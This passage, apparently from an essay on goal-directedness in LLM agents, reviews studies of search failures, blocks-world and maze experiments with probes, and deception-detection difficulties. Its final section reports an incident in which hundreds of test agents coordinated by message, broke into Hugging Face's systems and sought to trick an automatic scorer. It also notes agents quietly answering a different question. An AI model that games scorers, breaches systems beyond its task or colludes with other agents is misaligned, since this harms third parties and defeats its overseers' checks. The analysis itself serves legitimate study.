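An agent can also fail to change its route. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) uses a language model to sort failed searches by type. One type includes searches in which the agent keeps repeating exactly the same query although it returns nothing useful, and another includes searches in which the agent gets stuck in a loop. These agents resemble the network that ran to the end of the level whether or not the coin was there.

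Other failures are better evidence about an agent's skill than about whether it has a goal. *Explore Before Committing* attributes about 78% of failed runs on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, to the exploration stage, before the agent had settled on a reliable direction. These failures don't show that the agent wasn't searching, since a person who looks in the wrong places is still searching.

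These studies compare the agent's result with a known answer, so they can't show what it does when there is none. Requests with missing information are a little closer to that case. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested three research agents on such requests and found that agents may give a well-cited answer to a broader or different question, usually without signalling that anything was missing. Suppose the manager forgets to say which office she means, and the agent returns the lease for Leeds with careful references. We would expect this if the agent were looking for something she would accept. A human assistant might also guess, but would normally tell her so.

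*LifeSearch* (2026) reports that two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro, sometimes asked a follow-up question instead of starting their research. Nobody was there to reply, so the run could end without a report, and the researchers classed this as a failure. In an office, where someone could answer, asking "Which lease do you mean?" might be the best way to start looking.

### How far models use their abilities

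When an agent doesn't find something, it may lack the ability or it may not be trying very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, which defines goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal.

Their tasks take place in a simulated world of blocks, which the models can measure and stack by typing commands. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high. A single measurement of a 9 cm block is typically off by about 0.9 cm, and the average of nine measurements by about 0.3 cm. The researchers told the models that they could measure a block more than once.

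There were four main tasks, with three, four or five blocks:

- In *information gathering*, the model builds the tallest tower it can from two blocks, and has to measure the blocks to find out which are tallest.
- In *cognitive effort*, it knows the heights and works out how to divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- In *plan and execute*, it also has to build the two towers. One action in five may turn into a random one, and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes appear.
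- In the *combined* task, it has to do all of this without being given the heights.

To find out what each model could do, the researchers tested the necessary skills separately. For example, they asked it only to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it measured, planned and built as well as it had in the separate tests. The score is

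goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose the blocks are 6, 8 and 10 cm high. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower 16 cm high on average, and the tallest possible tower is 18 cm. If a model's measuring skill should give it an average of 17.6 cm, but its towers average only 17.2 cm, they beat the random average by 1.2 cm instead of the expected 1.6 cm, so its score is 1.2 / 1.6, or 0.75. If its towers averaged 17.6 cm, it would score 1 and count as fully goal-directed, even though it sometimes chose the wrong blocks. By this measure, a clumsy model can therefore be more goal-directed than a skilful one.

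Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each model 30 times for every combination of task and number of blocks. Most did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and on the tasks that involved measuring, their shortfall was too small for the researchers to be certain it was real.

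The clearest sign of a shortfall was that all the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. The larger task's longer text did not explain the difference. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor tower without doing so.

The researchers also varied the instructions given to Gemini 2.0 Flash. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it still did much worse than it could have. The encouragement may have made the model want the tall tower more, or it may have changed the model's picture of how a diligent assistant would behave.

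*GDM paper*, a discussion on the GreaterWrong website, criticises the measure for leaving little room to detect whether later models are more goal-directed, since Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 already score above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%. It also points out that the method needs tasks that divide neatly into parts. Finding a lease in a disorderly archive would be hard to divide this way.

Everitt and colleagues compared their scores with two signs of persistence. In one test, the model had to build a tower of 15 blocks, which collapsed at a certain height, and could then rebuild it or give up. Models with higher scores tended to rebuild more, except for the Gemini models. The other sign was how many times a model measured a single block before giving its estimate. But weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same command, so a high count could reflect a loop rather than an effort to be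 accurate. An agent that searched all night for a deleted lease might likewise be determined or just stuck. Psychologists test persistence in people in a similar way, by giving them anagrams, some of which have no solution.

A low score doesn't show that a model has no goal, since the model may have been trained to keep its answers short or finish quickly and be weighing the tower against those aims. A\* makes full use of its abilities on every map and would presumably score 1, so a high score doesn't show that a system has a goal of its own. The score measures how completely a system uses its abilities to bring about a given result, which is useful once we have another reason to think the system is trying to do so.

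### A map inside the model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines tests of behaviour with an examination of what the model represents. The agent, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, moved one square at a time through mazes written as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, the goal and its own position. The mazes ranged in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and in density from no inner walls to a dense maze. The researchers used the A\* search algorithm to find which moves lay on a shortest path and compared the agent's moves with these.

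The agent chose a best move 97.3% of the time in the smallest mazes and 78.7% of the time in the largest. Rotating a maze, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference. These changes would have exposed a habit like always moving right.

When a door blocked its way, the agent also fetched a key, opened the door and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. As with the cat at the mousehole, a few steps towards the key could fit more than one goal, but here we can remove the door and see whether the agent still heads for the key.

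In these mazes the agent could see the goal from the start, so it didn't have to look for it. The researchers also tried a version in which most of the maze was hidden, and squares appeared only when the agent came within three squares of them and had a clear view. The agent now had to find the goal first. It backtracked needlessly, ran into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. A stronger model, GPT-5.1-Thinking, also backtracked needlessly and went towards known dead ends. In its written reasoning, it concentrated on its current position and ignored what it had already tried.

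The researchers dropped this version because they couldn't tell whether the models lacked the ability or the goal. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it removed the part of the experiment that most resembled looking for something. Newer models may do better on the dropped version.

To find out what GPT-OSS-20B represented, the researchers trained probes on its activations in fully visible mazes. Each probe used the activations and a square's coordinates to predict whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. The more flexible kind of probe was right about 70% of the time, rising to 75.7% for 11 by 11 mazes. It placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average, but showed the walls less clearly. Its accuracy fell to about 60% with activations from after the model had written out its reasoning.

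Other probes predicted up to ten of the agent's moves at once. The best of them predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for a random guess. Before reasoning, the figure for getting all of the next five moves right was 7.3%, compared with about 0.1% for a random guess. The model therefore seems to carry some information about its later moves, as networks that play Sokoban and chess do.

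The researchers then tested whether the agent's moves made sense on the map they had decoded. If the model represents the goal one square too far to the left, for example, it may take a step that is wrong in the real maze but right for a goal in that square. On average, 82.5% of the moves were best moves on the decoded map.

| Size of maze | Best moves in the real maze | Best moves on the decoded map |
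|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% |

The decoded map fits the agent's moves no better than the real maze does at any of these sizes. It may still explain some mistakes, since 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the map. But a move can often be right by chance, because two of the four possible moves may be good. To judge the 57.9%, we would want to know how often the same moves were right on a map decoded from a different maze.

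The researchers think the fit was imperfect partly because they had limited each map to one position for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several likely positions, the maps fitted more of the moves than the real maze did. However, allowing more positions also makes more moves count as correct, so some improvement was to be expected.

### Could the agent be using the map?

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain certain information, not that the model uses it. A doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of her hand, but the child doesn't rely on her bones to know how old she is. Similarly, after a model reads a maze, its activations might contain information about the goal's position that has no effect on its next move. A flexible probe may also compute part of the answer itself from information scattered across the activations. The researchers tried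 to limit this by making their plan probes predict all the moves at once, so that no prediction could build on an earlier one.

An intervention tests whether a model uses information by changing that information and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. The researchers took pairs of mazes that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal, and in which the model made good but different moves. While the model was reading one maze, they replaced some of its activations with those from the other. If those activations controlled the choice, the model should have made the move that suited the other maze.

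Changing a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 runs. Changing all the layers at once could change the move, but only when the changes were made at the maze symbols or just before the model gave its move. The move stayed the same in all 144 control runs, where both mazes called for the same move, so the changes had not simply disrupted the model.

The failure with single layers doesn't prove that the model ignores the map. The researchers suspect that the information is spread over many layers, so changing one layer may leave copies in others. Replacing everything the model computed about one maze with what it computed about another did work, but that is almost like giving it the other maze to read, so it doesn't show that the decoded map in particular made the difference. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, changing a represented path in one layer was often enough to change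 the route.

A better intervention would change only the agent's representation of the goal's position. If the agent then went to the new position, got around obstacles and stopped there, the representation would be working much as we expect a goal to work. In the lease example, researchers could look for a representation that distinguishes signed documents from unsigned ones. Changing it should make the agent accept the draft and stop searching. If the agent accepted the draft but kept opening folders, the representation would affect which documents it treats as signed, but not what it is looking for.

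### Goals chosen in advance

In these experiments, the researchers choose the goal beforehand. Everitt and colleagues counted a tall tower as success, and the maze researchers labelled one square as the goal. Their probe located that square, but this doesn't show that the agent wanted to reach it, because the probe also located walls, which nobody thinks the agent wanted to reach.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that tests of behaviour and tests of internal states share a weakness, because both work only if researchers can list the possible goals and specify each one clearly. Probes also depend on a goal leaving some recognisable state inside the system. Against this, they cite research on mice whose brain cells tracked an animal's progress through a task instead of representing one particular goal. A probe trained to detect a certain destination might miss this. They suggest putting many agents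 into realistic simulations and studying how their behaviour develops, without deciding beforehand what the agents want.

Their criticism is a good reason not to treat 0.95 as a measure of how much Claude wants something. It is less of a problem for an experiment that compares two stated goals. We can choose "the signed lease" and "something the manager will accept" in advance, put an unsigned draft where the agent will come across it, and still be surprised by the result. But the experiment can't rule out a goal that nobody thought to compare. A simulation wouldn't remove the problem, because someone would still have to interpret what the agents did.

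*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) explains why it is hard to attribute even a stated goal to a language model. We usually connect beliefs, desires and actions, so knowing two of them lets us make a reasonable guess at the third. If a hungry dog walks past a closed cupboard, we may infer that it doesn't know there is food inside. We can be fairly sure of some of an animal's desires, such as food and safety, but with a language model we often know only what it does.

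Suppose the agent returns the unsigned draft and reports that it has found the signed lease. This behavior fits an agent that wants the signed lease and believes the draft is signed, but it also fits one that wants the manager's approval and knows the draft isn't signed. We could ask the model in a separate conversation whether the document is signed, but its answer may not show what it believed during the search.

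The beliefs of language models seem to depend heavily on context. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and had great difficulty getting it to drop this identity. When they gave it an implausible role in an invented scenario, it almost always dropped the role when told to stop role-playing. They think the first prompt may have changed what Gemini believed, while the second led it to role-play. The same problem could affect our test, because an agent that suspects the lease and the manager are invented may not be trying to find a document.

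Text is also ambiguous evidence because a chatbot's statements are nearly all it does. We can compare what a person says with what she does, and an agent allows more of this comparison than a chatbot. If an agent reports that the lease is signed but then drafts an email asking the landlord for a signature, it probably knows that the lease is unsigned. Smith and colleagues therefore suggest studying agents that take real actions, and testing them in closely related situations where one explanation predicts a change in behavior and the other doesn't. They warn that realistic cases can be harder to interpret because they allow more explanations.

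Even very good evidence would leave some uncertainty about an agent's goals. If a man has left his keycard at home, there may be no fact about whether he believes it is "on the bed", "in the bedroom" or "on a flat surface somewhere". Smith and colleagues accept this for beliefs, and it is plausible for goals too. We might never be able to say whether an agent wanted a signed lease or a signed PDF of one, but we could still have excellent evidence that it didn't want the draft.

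### Why the agents broke in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated what the agents were trying to achieve. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, roughly 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

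The test asked agents to exploit a particular weakness in a program. For many of them this was impossible, and many of those agents looked for a way to cheat. This was not a controlled test of what agents do when a search has no solution. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, but the investigators analysed only those that joined the exchange of messages, so their data don't show how many others reported failure.

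Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents behind the attack mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, rather than to steal the answers. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, reports that this was the most common reason in the agents' written reasoning. Other agents mentioned solutions to particular tasks, or access to shared equipment and passwords.

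The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents' situation also supports the investigators' judgement. Many agents were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution. They had also worked out how to produce the required final answer, but thought the scorer would reject it if they hadn't obtained it in the intended way. Such an agent has little reason to steal an answer and good reason to find out what the scorer checks.

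Other evidence is harder to interpret. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks but would give the others information about the scorer. They seem to have cared more about the group's project than about their own scores. But the agents that organised these experiments often recruited others that had little budget left or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. Even an agent that cared only about its own score would have had little to lose by agreeing in that position.

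Written reasoning is better evidence here than the line "Still looking for the signed version" in an office agent's log. The agents produced it while deciding what to do, and Smith and colleagues think present models struggle to carry out complicated deception without writing out their plans. But written reasoning isn't always an accurate account of why a model acts, and it leaves out any motive the model doesn't write down. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable, and they could not run the main model themselves. If they had been able to run it, they might have given one copy a full description of the scorer and another the answers to its tasks, to see which one stopped pursuing Hugging Face.

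Hundreds of agents had spent days looking for a way past a check, but they were wrong about the scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never switched the check on, and the agents' answers would have been accepted.
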